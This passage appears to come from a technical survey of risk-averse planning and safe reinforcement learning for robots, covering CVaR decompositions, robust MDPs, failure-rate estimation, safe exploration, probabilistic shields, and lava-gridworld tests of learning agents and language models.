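VaR depends only on the probability of falling short of some level, and that probability can be split between branches. Suppose the robot's target is a reward of at least 10, with at most a 30% chance of getting less. The planner can divide the 30% between A and B however it likes. Allocating all of it to A permits a shortfall in 60% of the runs that start there. The gamble meets this limit because it falls short in only 40% of those runs, but passing does not because it always falls short.

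With VaR, the planner chooses both the division of the tail fraction and the action to maximise the result, so the order of the two steps makes no difference. The order matters with CVaR because the division has to minimise the result while the actions maximise it. Hau and colleagues prove that carrying the tail fraction gives optimal policies for VaR over any finite number of steps, but this guarantee doesn't extend to CVaR.

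### No single policy for every starting level

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, show that a better algorithm can't, in general, make one table work for every α. They use the three-action example from Hau and colleagues, where the best action in one state depends on the starting tail fraction.

| Starting tail fraction | Best action | Running tail fraction on reaching the state |
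|---|---|---|
| 25% | Second | 50% |
| 50% | Third | 50% |
| 75% | First | 50% |

A policy that depends only on the state and the running tail fraction has the same inputs in all three rows, so it takes the same action in each and is wrong in at least two. This limitation seems minor for most robots, because the owner can choose one α before the mission. The proof covers only deterministic policies.

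Godbout and Durand also explain how a policy can appear better than it is. In the same example, with a starting tail fraction of 50%, the faulty plan takes the second action because it assumes the running tail fraction is still 50%. But the worst half of the runs then all pass through the state where it takes that action, so the correct tail fraction there is 100%, and at 100% the plan would have specified the first action. No assignment of tail fractions fits both the plan and its results. Godbout and Durand prove that whenever the reported value is wrong, it is too optimistic. A safety team could therefore recheck a finished plan by simulating it and averaging the worst runs, which would expose the error but wouldn't find a better plan.

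### When the robot cannot see its state

In a partially observable problem, averaging can also hide danger within a single step. Suppose a planner represents its belief by 200 equally likely positions, and driving forward has a cost of 50 from ten of them and 1 from the rest. The average cost is 3.45. The CVaR at 10% is the average cost over the worst 20 positions, which include all ten dangerous ones, so it is 25.5.

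Pariente and Indelman propose charging the robot this CVaR at each step and then adding up the charges and averaging over the future as usual. The Bellman equation keeps its ordinary form, so an existing POMDP planner needs only a new cost calculation. They prove three kinds of guarantee:

- The error from sampling future beliefs has a bound that doesn't depend on α. It shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of samples per step.
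- The error from representing a belief by a finite set of positions has a bound that contains the factor 1/α once, instead of once per step as in nested CVaR.
- Adding the two bounds limits the total error relative to the true POMDP.

The first guarantee is weak at practical sample sizes. For five further steps, costs between 0 and 50, and 100 samples per step, the error bound at 95% confidence is 249, while the largest possible error is 250. This search would also require ten billion sampled beliefs. Still, the result shows that a smaller α needn't make sampling harder, which is an advantage over nested CVaR.

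The tests used faster tree-search planners, which the theorems don't cover. Pariente and Indelman compared the standard planner POMCPOW with versions that used nested and per-step CVaR in four simulated tasks with α = 10%. The table gives the average number of dangerous events per run over 500 runs.

| Task | Standard | Nested CVaR | Per-step CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, obstacle hits | 2.28 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
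| Pushing an object, collisions | 2.79 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| Laser tag, steps in danger areas | 4.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Pac-Man, ghost collisions | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Both risk-averse versions were safer than the standard planner in every task, but neither was always safer than the other. In laser tag, entering a danger area gave a reward of +10 nine times in ten and −90 otherwise. These rewards average to zero, so the standard planner had no reason to avoid the danger areas. In the pushing task, where the route to the goal passed close to an obstacle, the per-step version reached the goal in only 33% of runs, compared with 64% for the standard planner and 71% for the nested version.

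### What per-step tails leave out

Pariente and Indelman caution that their method doesn't directly control the tail of the total cost, and that it may understate the risk of a whole trajectory when costs at different steps are strongly correlated. Suppose a robot has a 5% chance of a hidden motor fault that adds 10 minutes to each of five steps. The total delay is 50 minutes in 5% of runs, so its static CVaR at 10% is 25 minutes. If the first step reveals whether the fault exists, the planner counts a CVaR of 5 minutes for that step. The remaining delay is then certain, either 40 minutes or zero, so the planner adds only its average, 0.05 × 40 = 2 minutes. The planner's total is 7 minutes, compared with a static CVaR of 25 minutes for the same delays.

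With perfect sensing, per-step CVaR reduces to ordinary expected cost. A robot that always knows where it is would take the ledge at a 50-minute penalty, whatever the value of α. Per-step CVaR therefore protects against sensing noise but not action noise, so it is a poor choice on its own for a robot whose main danger is slipping. In the four simulated tasks, the per-step planners also had the best static CVaR of the total cost, so reducing per-step risk can also reduce total risk in practice.

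*Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) instead applies CVaR to the total cost of the whole run. It speeds up the calculation with a simpler model of the robot's motion or sensors, which gives upper and lower bounds on the CVaR under the original model. If one action's lower bound is above another's upper bound, the planner can discard the first action without evaluating it in full. Pariente and Indelman report substantial savings in computation. Their method evaluates given policies, so it avoids the swapped minimum and maximum. However, it averages each step's cost over the belief before adding up the steps, so a hidden danger like the ten bad positions would again count for only 3.45.

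## When the estimated chance of disaster is wrong

Every criterion so far assumes that the transition probabilities are known. In practice, someone has to estimate them, and the estimate for a fall that happens once in a thousand crossings can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. How much the error matters depends on the criterion. Suppose the road's true risk is 1% instead of 0.1%.

| Criterion | Choice if the road's risk is 0.1% | Choice if it is 1% |
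|---|---|---|
| Failure penalty D | Road if D is above 101 minutes | Road if D is above 114 minutes |
| Goal probability first | Road | Road |
| Chance constraint, Δ = 0.5% | Road | No route meets the limit |
| CVaR at 10%, 50-minute penalty | Road | Road |
| CVaR at 0.5%, 50-minute penalty | Road | Ledge |

The ledge and the road now tie when 4 + 0.08D = 12 + 0.01D, where D is the failure penalty, so D = 8/0.07, or about 114 minutes. A tenfold error in the road's chance of failure raises the threshold by only 13%, because most of the difference between the two routes' chances comes from the ledge's 8%.

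The same error is serious under the chance constraint. A planner that relies on the 0.1% figure sends the robot by road and reports that the plan meets the 0.5% limit, when the true risk is 1%, twice the limit. With CVaR at 0.5%, the wrong figure happens to lead to the safer choice, the road. At the true risk of 1%, the worst 0.5% of road crossings are all falls, so CVaR would rank the ledge first, as it does for very small α.

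Even where the choice stays the same, an owner who budgeted for one fall in 1,000 crossings will have about ten.

### How many crossings it takes to know

If each crossing of a route has a risk p of a fall, the chance of n independent crossings without a fall is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, so n crossings without a fall support a risk below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the risk is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 crossings without a fall, or 1,000 days at three crossings a day. If the robot falls once during the test, it takes about 4,700 crossings in total, and if it falls twice, it takes about 6,300.

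A safe route can easily fail this test. If the true risk of a fall is 0.05% per crossing, the chance of 3,000 crossings without a fall is only 22%. The risk would have to be about 0.0035%, or one fall in 28,000 crossings, for the route to have a 90% chance of passing.

Measuring the rate takes even more data than showing that it is below a limit. As with a planner's samples, estimating a 0.1% rate with a typical error of a tenth of its value takes about 100,000 plain runs, and getting that close 95% of the time takes about 384,000. On the real road, 100,000 crossings would take more than two years of continuous driving.

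These numbers hold only if the crossings are independent. If the main danger is ice, and the robot makes 3,000 crossings over 100 days, the test samples the weather only 100 times. A clean record then supports only the claim that fewer than 3% of days are dangerous. New tyres or new software may also change the risk, in which case the count has to start again.

### Searching for failures in a simulator

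Simulated crossings take fewer resources than real ones, and a tester can learn more from each one by using importance sampling. The method works for checking a finished policy much as it does inside a planner. In the earlier example, where 10% of the simulated road crossings end in a fall, about 900 runs give the same accuracy as 100,000 ordinary ones.

The tester has to know which disturbances cause falls. Suppose ice causes half of the road's falls and loose stones cause the other half, but the tester makes only the ice falls more frequent. In 900 runs, there is a two-thirds chance of seeing no falls on stones. The tester would then estimate the risk at about 0.05%, with an apparent error of a tenth of that, and could not tell from the sample that the true risk is 0.1%.

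The splitting method needs less advance knowledge. Suppose a robot falls off the road by skidding, sliding to the verge and then going over it. The chance of a skid is 10%, and each later stage has a 10% chance of following the one before it.

1. Simulate 2,700 crossings, of which about 270 will include a skid.
2. Start 2,700 new runs from copies of those skids. About 270 will reach the verge.
3. Start 2,700 more from the verge and count the falls.
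4. Multiply the three fractions to estimate the risk.

Under ideal conditions, the estimate from these 8,100 partial runs has a typical error of 10%. In adaptive versions, the program sets the stages itself, for example by keeping the 10% of runs that came closest to the edge. This fails if the usual measure of closeness is misleading, as when a hidden motor fault can throw the robot off the road even from the centre.

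A program can also search for a failure by varying the gusts and slips and favouring likely sequences that end in a fall. This is a good way to find a design fault, but finding one fall doesn't show how often falls happen, and a search that finds none may just have been a poor one.

All of these methods also inherit the simulator's errors. If the simulated slip rate for the ledge is too low, a million runs will give a precise estimate of the risk, but that estimate will also be too low.

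### Planning for the worst plausible model

A planner can allow for such errors when it chooses a policy. A robust MDP replaces the transition probabilities with an ambiguity set, the set of probabilities that the planner treats as possible, and the planner minimises the expected cost under the worst member of that set. Research on these models has been active since the mid-2000s, according to Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The Bellman equation gains a maximum:

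J(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + max over T in U(s, a) of Σ T(s′) · J(s′) ]

Here U(s, a) is the ambiguity set for action a in state s. In each backup, the planner finds the worst probabilities for each action, then picks the action with the lowest resulting cost.

Suppose the owner has seen 300 crossings by road without a fall. This record is consistent with any risk up to about 1%, so the ambiguity set could run from 0 to 1%. The robust planner uses the worst case, 1%, and takes the road only if D is above 114 minutes. If the ledge's risk could also be as high as 15%, the threshold drops to 8/0.14, or 57 minutes. Allowing for errors can therefore favour either route, depending on which route's risk is more uncertain.

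When an action has many possible results, the modeller needs a rule that defines which probability distributions to consider. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, divide these into parametric rules, rules based on moments and rules that limit the discrepancy from an estimate. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) uses the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and alternative probabilities, because planners can solve the resulting problems very efficiently. With an L1 limit of 0.02, the worst case moves one percentage point of probability from the best next state to the worst. On the ledge, this raises the chance of a slip from 2.06% to 3.06% per step, and the risk over the whole crossing from 8.0% to 11.7%.

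### Why the worst case can be too bad

The 11.7% figure assumes that all four steps are as bad as possible at once. The equation allows this because it assumes rectangularity, which in its common form means that the worst probabilities for each state and action can be chosen independently of those for any other. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) describes the elements of the sets as freely combinable.

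Choosing the worst case separately for each part of a route can combine conditions that cannot occur together. Suppose the first half of a ledge is dangerous only in a west wind and the second half only in an east wind, and each half carries a 4% risk in its dangerous wind. If the wind blows from the west or the east all day, the risk of crossing the ledge is 4%. A rectangular worst case combines a west wind on the first half with an east wind on the second, which gives a risk of 7.8%.

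Without such an assumption, the problem can become intractable. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that for general ambiguity sets, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems. The best policy may also have to be randomised and depend on the history.

A weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, keeps the states separate but lets the modeller link the actions within a state. Suppose a rockslide has blocked one of two paths at a fork, and the robot doesn't know which. The blocked path has a 10% chance of a fall and the other has none. If the worst case treats the paths separately, both have a 10% risk. If the model includes that only one is blocked, choosing by coin toss guarantees a 5% risk, while any fixed choice could have a 10% risk. Choosing at random here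 protects the robot against a wrong model, which seems a better reason to do it than using up a risk allowance.

Another approach limits how many states can be worse than expected. Grand-Clément's notes cover one version, called "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice". If only one of the ledge's four steps can have the higher slip rate, the worst-case risk is 8.9% instead of 11.7%.

### Sampled models, regret and beliefs

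A planner can also keep a finite list of complete models. In the wind example, one model has a west wind all day and the other an east wind, so the planner correctly calculates the worst-case risk as 4%. According to lecture slides from PRISM, a software project for analysing probabilistic models, this approach captures links between transitions and lets a robot adapt as it learns which model fits, but the best policy becomes hard to find, so planners use approximations.

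Regret is another way to reduce over-caution. The regret of a policy under a given model is its cost minus the lowest cost that any policy could have achieved under that model. The planner minimises the largest regret over all the models. With D = 110 minutes, the hillside gives different answers for cost and regret:

| Route | Cost if the road's risk is 0.1% | Cost if it is 1% | Highest cost | Highest regret |
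|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 12.80 | 12.80 | 12.80 | 0.69 |
| Bank | 13.20 | 13.20 | 13.20 | 1.09 |
| Road | 12.11 | 13.10 | 13.10 | 0.30 |

A planner that minimises the highest cost takes the ledge, with its 8% chance of a fall, because the road's risk might be as high as 1%. This is odd for a method meant to be cautious. A planner that minimises the highest regret takes the road, since the robot loses at most 0.30 minutes by doing so.

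A Bayesian planner assigns each model a probability and averages over the models. If fall risks of 0.1% and 1% are equally likely, the road averages 12.6 minutes and is again the best choice. After 300 crossings without a fall, the planner lowers the probability of the 1% model from 50% to 6%, which reduces the average risk from 0.55% to 0.16%.

PRISM's slides give the example of a vehicle in an unknown current. The five candidate models are no current and a current in each of four directions, and each starts with a 20% probability. Moving north works with certainty in two of the models and 80% of the time in the other three, so the overall chance of success is 88%. If the move works, the first two models rise to 22.7% each and the others fall to 18.2% each. If the vehicle stays where it is, that single result identifies a south current, because no other model allows it. The next attempt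 to go north then has an 80% chance of working.

A Bayes-adaptive MDP includes the robot's changing beliefs in its state. Its best policy balances learning about the current against making progress. The number of possible histories is unlimited, so the slides use tree search to find an approximate solution. Catastrophes make this learning harder because the most informative observation about the road's risk is a fall, so the robot has to learn from lesser signs, such as small skids.

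### Risk aversion as doubt about the model

Robust planning and risk-sensitive planning are equivalent in some cases. Osogami proved in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (2012) that nested CVaR, which applies CVaR at each step, has the same optimal policies as a robust MDP in which every transition probability may grow by a factor of up to 1/α, provided that the probabilities still add up to 1.

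If the planner treats each crossing as one action, α = 10% lets the road's risk rise from 0.1% to 1% and the ledge's from 8% to 80%. With a 50-minute penalty, the worst-case averages are 12 + 0.01 × 50 = 12.5 minutes for the road and 4 + 0.8 × 50 = 44 minutes for the ledge, the same as the earlier CVaR figures. Nested CVaR can become so cautious over several steps because the corresponding ambiguity set is rectangular, which allows the tenfold increase again at every step.

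The exponential criterion corresponds to a softer kind of robustness, in which any probabilities are possible but less plausible ones count for less. For probabilities p in the model and q in the altered version,

certainty equivalent = max over q of [ average cost under q − (1/θ) · KL(q, p) ]

The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(q, p) is the sum of q · ln(q/p) over all outcomes, and it grows as q moves away from p. Osogami's paper gives the weight on the divergence as θ, the risk parameter, but the equality holds only with 1/θ. On the ledge with θ = 0.1, the maximum occurs when the chance of a fall under q is 93%. The average cost under q is then 50.4 minutes, and subtracting the weighted divergence of 20.9 gives the earlier certainty equivalent of 29.5.

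An owner can therefore also choose α by how far too low the estimates might be. A value of 10% makes sense if they could be too low by a factor of ten, but it allows the same factor for a risk measured over thousands of crossings as for a guess. Osogami points out that the set can differ between states and actions, so a modeller could allow a factor of ten on the road and only 1.2 on a well-tested ledge.

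Osogami also considers CVaR's set inflexible, because a small α leaves out good outcomes altogether. At α = 5%, the planner treats a fall from the ledge as certain. Giving half the weight to CVaR at 5% and half to the ordinary average lowers the probability the planner uses to 54%. Robust planning benefits too, because ordinary dynamic programming with a risk measure at each step can solve some robust problems that would otherwise look difficult.

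### A hazard that moves

A related problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. The hazards it meets later may not be where they were in training. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), at the AI company DeepMind, built a small test of this in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In their lava world, an agent has to cross a grid to a goal without stepping into a lake of lava. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each step. The agent trains on a single grid and is then tested with the safe bridge across the lava moved one cell up or down.

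Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. The maximum score is about 40, but in the shifted grids Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. Both failures probably contributed to the averages, which fall between the score for a quick fall into the lava (about −52) and the score for using up all 100 steps (−100).

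The agents received the full layout of the new grid as input, including the lava. Leike and colleagues suggest either a policy that senses and avoids the lava or a risk-sensitive one that keeps as far from it as possible in the training grid. A one-cell margin would be enough here only because the designers moved the bridge by one cell.

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), Kenton, Filos and colleagues found that a standard algorithm trained on 1,000 grids, each 5 by 5 with one lava cell, still entered the lava in some grids it hadn't seen. Averaging the estimates of nine separately trained networks reduced these failures. A similar method gave no significant improvement in CoinRun, a platform game where the agent falls into lava several steps after a bad jump and can't correct its course in the air.

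### Language models in the lava world

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the same grids into text and gave them to language models that had not been trained on the task. The prompt included the grid and the four possible moves but no explanation of the goal or the dangers. Each model played a total of 100 runs across five random seeds, with at most 50 steps per run.

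| Model | Average score (maximum about 40) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −6.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | −34.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −34.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −54.7 |

Çağatan and Zhao give average scores for this grid but no success rates. They describe one successful run that scored 40 and one fall that scored −55. If every run had scored one or the other, Qwen3-235B-Thinking would have reached the goal about half the time, the two GPT models about a fifth of the time, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct almost never. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

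In the failed run, GPT-5-mini moved below the row of lava and then to the right. At the fifth step, it wrote that the agent was "directly underneath the clear gap", but there was still a lava cell above it. It moved up into the lava, which ended the run. The model had correctly identified the lava and the move worked as intended, but it had misjudged its own position. Neither a larger penalty for lava nor a model of slips would have prevented the failure, though a margin of one extra cell might have.

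These results aren't directly comparable with those from 2017, because the language models weren't first trained on a grid with the bridge in a different place. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on the lava world by reinforcement learning. The models had scored between −52 and −60 before this training, and improved steadily in both training and validation runs. But Leike and colleagues caution that tests can reveal a problem but can't prove that there is none.

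### Hazards that are not in the model

No value of α accounts for a hazard to which the model gives zero probability, because multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero. The exponential criterion has the same limit, since the divergence is infinite for any altered model that gives such a hazard a positive probability. An L1 set can give the hazard some probability, but only if the model has a state for it, so the set cannot cover rockfall if nobody thought to include a state in which a rock hits the robot.

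A modeller can reserve some probability for unknown causes of disaster. Adding 0.5 percentage points to the risk of all three routes leaves the threshold between the ledge and the road at 101 minutes, because the addition cancels out when the two are compared. This reserve matters more for deciding whether to go at all. It would also rule out the road under a 0.5% limit, since the road's total risk would be 0.6%.

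The robot can also check its model against what happens. If the model predicts an average of two slips on a stretch of ground, the chance of ten or more is about one in 20,000. A robot that slips ten times there probably has the wrong model, and it should stop or ask for help. This check works only for hazards that give some warning, which rockfall may not.

Real crossings can reveal hazards that nobody thought to simulate. A record of 3,000 clean, independent crossings supports a risk below 0.1% from all causes, whereas a million clean runs in a simulator cover only the causes that someone programmed. The real record applies only to similar conditions, so crossings in a dry summer provide no evidence about ice.

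## Learning near hazards and blocking dangerous actions

Real crossings are the best check on a model, but they can destroy the robot. Estimating the ledge's 8% chance of a fall with a typical error of 0.8 percentage points takes about 1,150 crossings, and about 92 of those end in a fall. A robot that has to learn its action noise by acting needs a way to limit the damage while it still knows little.

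### Cliff walking

A standard exercise from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* compares how two learning algorithms behave near a hazard. *LEARN_CW_Script* (Weatherwax, 2007) uses a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. Every ordinary move has a reward of −1. Moving onto a cliff cell has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start.

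Both algorithms keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After a move to state s′ with reward r, they shift the estimate a little towards a target:

- Q-learning's target is r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).
- Sarsa's target is r + Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next.

To explore, both agents pick one of the four directions at random 10% of the time, so at each cell along the edge they have a 2.5% chance of stepping off.

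Q-learning computes its target as if the next move will be the best one, ignoring random moves. It learns the path along the edge, which takes 13 moves and has a return, or total reward, of −13 without random moves. While it explores, about a quarter of its attempts end in a fall, and its average return is around −50. Sarsa's target includes the random moves. Each of the ten cells along the edge has a 2.5% chance of a fall that loses 100 points, which lowers the average return by about 25 points in total. The path along the top row takes four extra moves, which lower the return by only 4 points, so Sarsa learns that path. Its return is −17 without random moves and about −22 with them.

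Both algorithms maximise the average return, so this is not an example of risk aversion, although people sometimes take it as one. Sarsa treats its own exploration as part of the noise. If the share of random moves fell well below 1%, the edge path would be best for Sarsa too. If the random moves came from wind instead of exploration, Q-learning would also keep away from the edge, because the wind would affect the transitions it learns from.

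Falling off the cliff isn't a real catastrophe either, since the agent loses 100 points and starts again. Both agents fall many times before they learn to avoid it. They store a separate value for each cell, so they don't learn from a fall in one cell that the next is also dangerous.

### Exploring only where the robot can get back

Most exploration algorithms send the robot to states it has rarely visited. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the guarantees for these algorithms assume ergodicity, meaning that any state can be reached from any other under some policy. A robot could then undo every mistake, but the assumption fails in environments with dead ends.

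Their alternative requires that, if someone recalls the robot at a random moment, it can return to its starting point with probability at least δ, which they call the safety level. A safety level of 98% is in effect a chance constraint that allows at most a 2% chance of being stranded.

This probability accounts for the robot's uncertainty about the terrain, so one return policy has to work across all the models the robot considers possible. Suppose the way back is equally likely to be uphill or to the left, and a wrong turn is irreversible. A way back exists in both models, but the robot has only a 50% chance of taking it.

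Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy meets a given safety level is NP-hard. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a map on which each passage is open only if a particular statement is true. To determine whether the robot could ever get back, the planner has to check whether some combination of true and false statements opens a complete path.

They therefore use an approximation that can underestimate the chance of getting home but never overestimates it. It replaces the uncertain model with its average and subtracts a correction. Suppose the robot can only get back by climbing a step, and there is an 80% chance that the step is low enough to climb. The true chance of returning is 80%, since trying again doesn't help if the step is too high. In the average model, each attempt has a fresh 80% chance, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get home. The correction subtracts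 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt. With 1.25 attempts on average, the estimated chance of returning is 60%. The estimated risk of being stranded is then 40%, twice the true risk of 20%. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor of two in one of their examples.

The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Find the return policy with the highest corrected chance of getting home. This is an ordinary MDP.
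2. Find the exploration policy that should reveal the most while keeping the corrected chance at or above δ. This is a constrained MDP.
3. Take one action, observe the surroundings and update the beliefs.

They tested it on a simulated rover that explored a 2 km by 1 km area of real Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it couldn't leave. The table shows how much the rover learned, measured by the reduction in entropy, or uncertainty, of its height map.

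| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the average model without the correction did just as badly, even with the safety level δ set at 98%. At 100%, safe exploration wasn't possible.

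The results show that a safety constraint can help a robot learn more, since a stranded robot learns almost nothing. Moldovan and Abbeel give only one result for each δ and no failure rates, so it is unclear how often a rover with δ = 70% would actually be stranded. The simulated moves were also deterministic, so all the uncertainty was about the terrain. Being able to get home is also a narrow definition of safety, because a robot could knock someone over and still meet it.

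### Limits that hold only on average or after training

Constrained reinforcement learning applies the constrained MDP to a robot that doesn't know the transition probabilities. Many algorithms adjust the multiplier λ, the weight on each unit of cost, based on the costs the robot has recently incurred.

An algorithm of this kind needs failures to set the penalty for them. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of a fall per run, and the agent's fall rate drops steadily from 20% to 1% over its first 1,000 runs. By the time the agent meets the limit, it has fallen about 105 times. The finished policy may satisfy the constraint, but a robot trained this way would still have taken those falls.

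Meeting the limit on average can also hide days on which the risk is far higher, as with the loose ground on the bank.

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, found that such agents may also stop moving. About 94% of runs in their simulated grid contained no lava, but an agent lost 1,000 points for stepping into lava and gained only 10 for reaching the goal. They ran each algorithm five times. One constrained algorithm, CPO, learned a fairly good policy, but another, PPO-Lagrangian, ended with a negative return. A risk-averse algorithm based on CVaR learned to stay almost still.

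The paper's own method, ShieldPPO, records each catastrophic action in a table and never allows it again in the same state. It was the only method tested that reliably learned the best policy. When ten agents shared one table, they learned about ten times faster than with separate tables.

Each mistake still happens once, and the agent has to be told immediately which action caused it. Action noise makes the rule much less useful. On the hillside, the rule would close the road after the first fall, even though the risk there is only 0.1%. The ledge would have a 43% chance of still being open after ten crossings.

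### How a probabilistic shield works

A robot with a model can block actions according to their probability of disaster, before any disaster happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) proposed a shield that blocks an action if its chance of a safety violation exceeds that of the safest option by more than a set amount. With an allowance of 5 percentage points, the shield would block the ledge while the road was open but allow it if there were no other option.

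Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a fixed threshold θ and a horizon of h steps. Let R(k, s) be the lowest achievable chance of entering a hazard state within k steps from state s. It is 1 in a hazard state, and with no steps left it is 0 everywhere else. For an action a,

R(k, s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · R(k − 1, s′)

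and R(k, s) is the smallest of these values over all actions. The shield then works as follows:

1. Compute R for one step, then two, and so on up to h.
2. In the robot's current state, allow every action for which R(h, s, a) is at most θ.
3. If no action qualifies, allow only the safest action and any others within a small margin of it.
4. If the agent's preferred action is allowed, carry it out. Otherwise, carry out the best allowed action according to the agent's own estimates.

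The horizon has to be long enough to cover the danger. Suppose θ is 5% and a robot that steps onto the ledge can't stop or turn back. The risk over four steps is 8%, so a shield with h = 4 blocks the first step. The risk over two steps is only 4.1%, so a shield with h = 2 allows the first step. It also allows the other three, because it never counts the risk of more than two steps at a time.

### How allowed risks add up

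A longer horizon doesn't help if the robot can stop safely anywhere on the ledge, because the shield evaluates each step as if the robot will stop right after it. A 5% threshold therefore acts like a per-step limit and allows all four steps.

Brorholt and colleagues accept this weakness to keep the calculation manageable. Their shield has no memory, so it doesn't account for the risk the robot has already taken. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, make the same criticism of the 2018 design and its variants, which don't guarantee any overall level of safety.

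Adding memory helps, but it can strand the robot. With a total allowance of 5%, the shield would permit two steps along the ledge and forbid the third, leaving the robot stuck halfway because going back is as dangerous as going on. A planner that considered the whole crossing would not have sent the robot onto the ledge.

Heck and colleagues also prove that the usual kind of shield, which has information only about the robot's current state, cannot guarantee a limit on total risk without interfering with some policies that meet the limit. In their example, the robot is equally likely to reach either of two states, and the limit on total risk is 50%. In each state it can act safely or take an action that certainly leads to a hazard. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one of the states meets the limit. If the shield allows that action in both states, the risk can reach 100%, but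 if it blocks the action in either, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

They then examine several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour in the places it can't observe, and in their experiments it permitted the same actions as a shield that allows no avoidable risk. An optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour there and blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its guarantee is weaker. A third kind starts out strict and permits more actions as it processes records of the agent's choices. It keeps the full guarantee and permitted significantly more than the other safe shields, though it may need many records.

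The agent could also get around the theorem by declaring in advance how much risk it will take in each place, so that the shield could check the total. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) enlarges the state and action spaces, and proves that an agent trained with its shield is safe and can earn close to the best possible reward. The larger problem may take longer to learn. The guarantee also requires the safety-relevant transition probabilities, which a robot still learning its action noise doesn't have.

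### Shields for unknown probabilities

Brorholt and colleagues assume the robot knows which results each action can have, but not how likely they are. The robot counts the results as it explores, calculates an interval for each probability, and updates the shield from time to time. Suppose the interval for an action's chance of leading to a hazard is 10% to 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the 10% and allows it.

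Both can fail badly on the hillside. One of their interval methods uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any probability but gives very loose bounds for rare events. After 300 road crossings without a fall, it puts the upper limit on the probability of a fall at 7.8% with 95% confidence, whereas the calculation for clean records gives about 1%. A robust shield with a 5% threshold would still block the road. If it had blocked the road from the start, the robot would have no crossings to count, and the shield might never unblock the road.

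An optimistic shield with the same threshold would let the agent cross the ledge until the lower limit of the interval for the risk of falling rose above 5%. If the true risk is 8%, that takes about 2,000 crossings and 160 falls. So many falls are acceptable only in a simulator, and Brorholt and colleagues assume that the agent can practise in one that matches the real environment.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plans for the worst transition probabilities in an ambiguity set learned from samples. It proves that its shield admits exactly the policies that are safe under those probabilities. This result is consistent with the impossibility theorem only if the shield is of a richer kind than the theorem covers, perhaps one that tracks how the agent divides its risk. In the experiments, the shields kept agents safe in unknown environments, and the agents' returns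 improved with more samples. However, collecting those samples may be the most dangerous part of the process.

### When safety blocks all progress

A shield that replaces every dangerous action with "stop" can keep a robot safe but prevent it from finishing its task. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) tried to fix this with a shield that looks for a better replacement. Dyna-Q is Q-learning with extra training in a model of the environment. If the agent's plan isn't safe for the next N steps, the shield copies the Q values for nearby states and simulates moves with unsafe actions already replaced. It then uses the results to update the copy and picks an action from it.

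They tested this in two grid worlds, 6 by 6 or 7 by 7 cells, whose layout changed after training. In the first, new obstacles blocked the learned path. In the second, a gate that had been open in training stayed closed until the third time step. The table gives the number of steps relative to the shortest safe path, averaged over several starting cells.

| Method | New obstacles | Closed gate |
|---|---|---|
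| Stop before any unsafe action | Never arrived | 1.000 |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | Never arrived | 1.073 |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.058 |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.050 |
| Retrained in the new layout | 1.000 | 1.354 |

Looking one step further ahead was enough to get past the new obstacles. Increasing N from 1 to 2 in that world improved the path slightly and raised the computation time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds. The simple shield did best at the gate, but only because waiting there happened to be right. Jin and colleagues note that the shield would also have waited if the gate had stayed closed so long that a detour was quicker.

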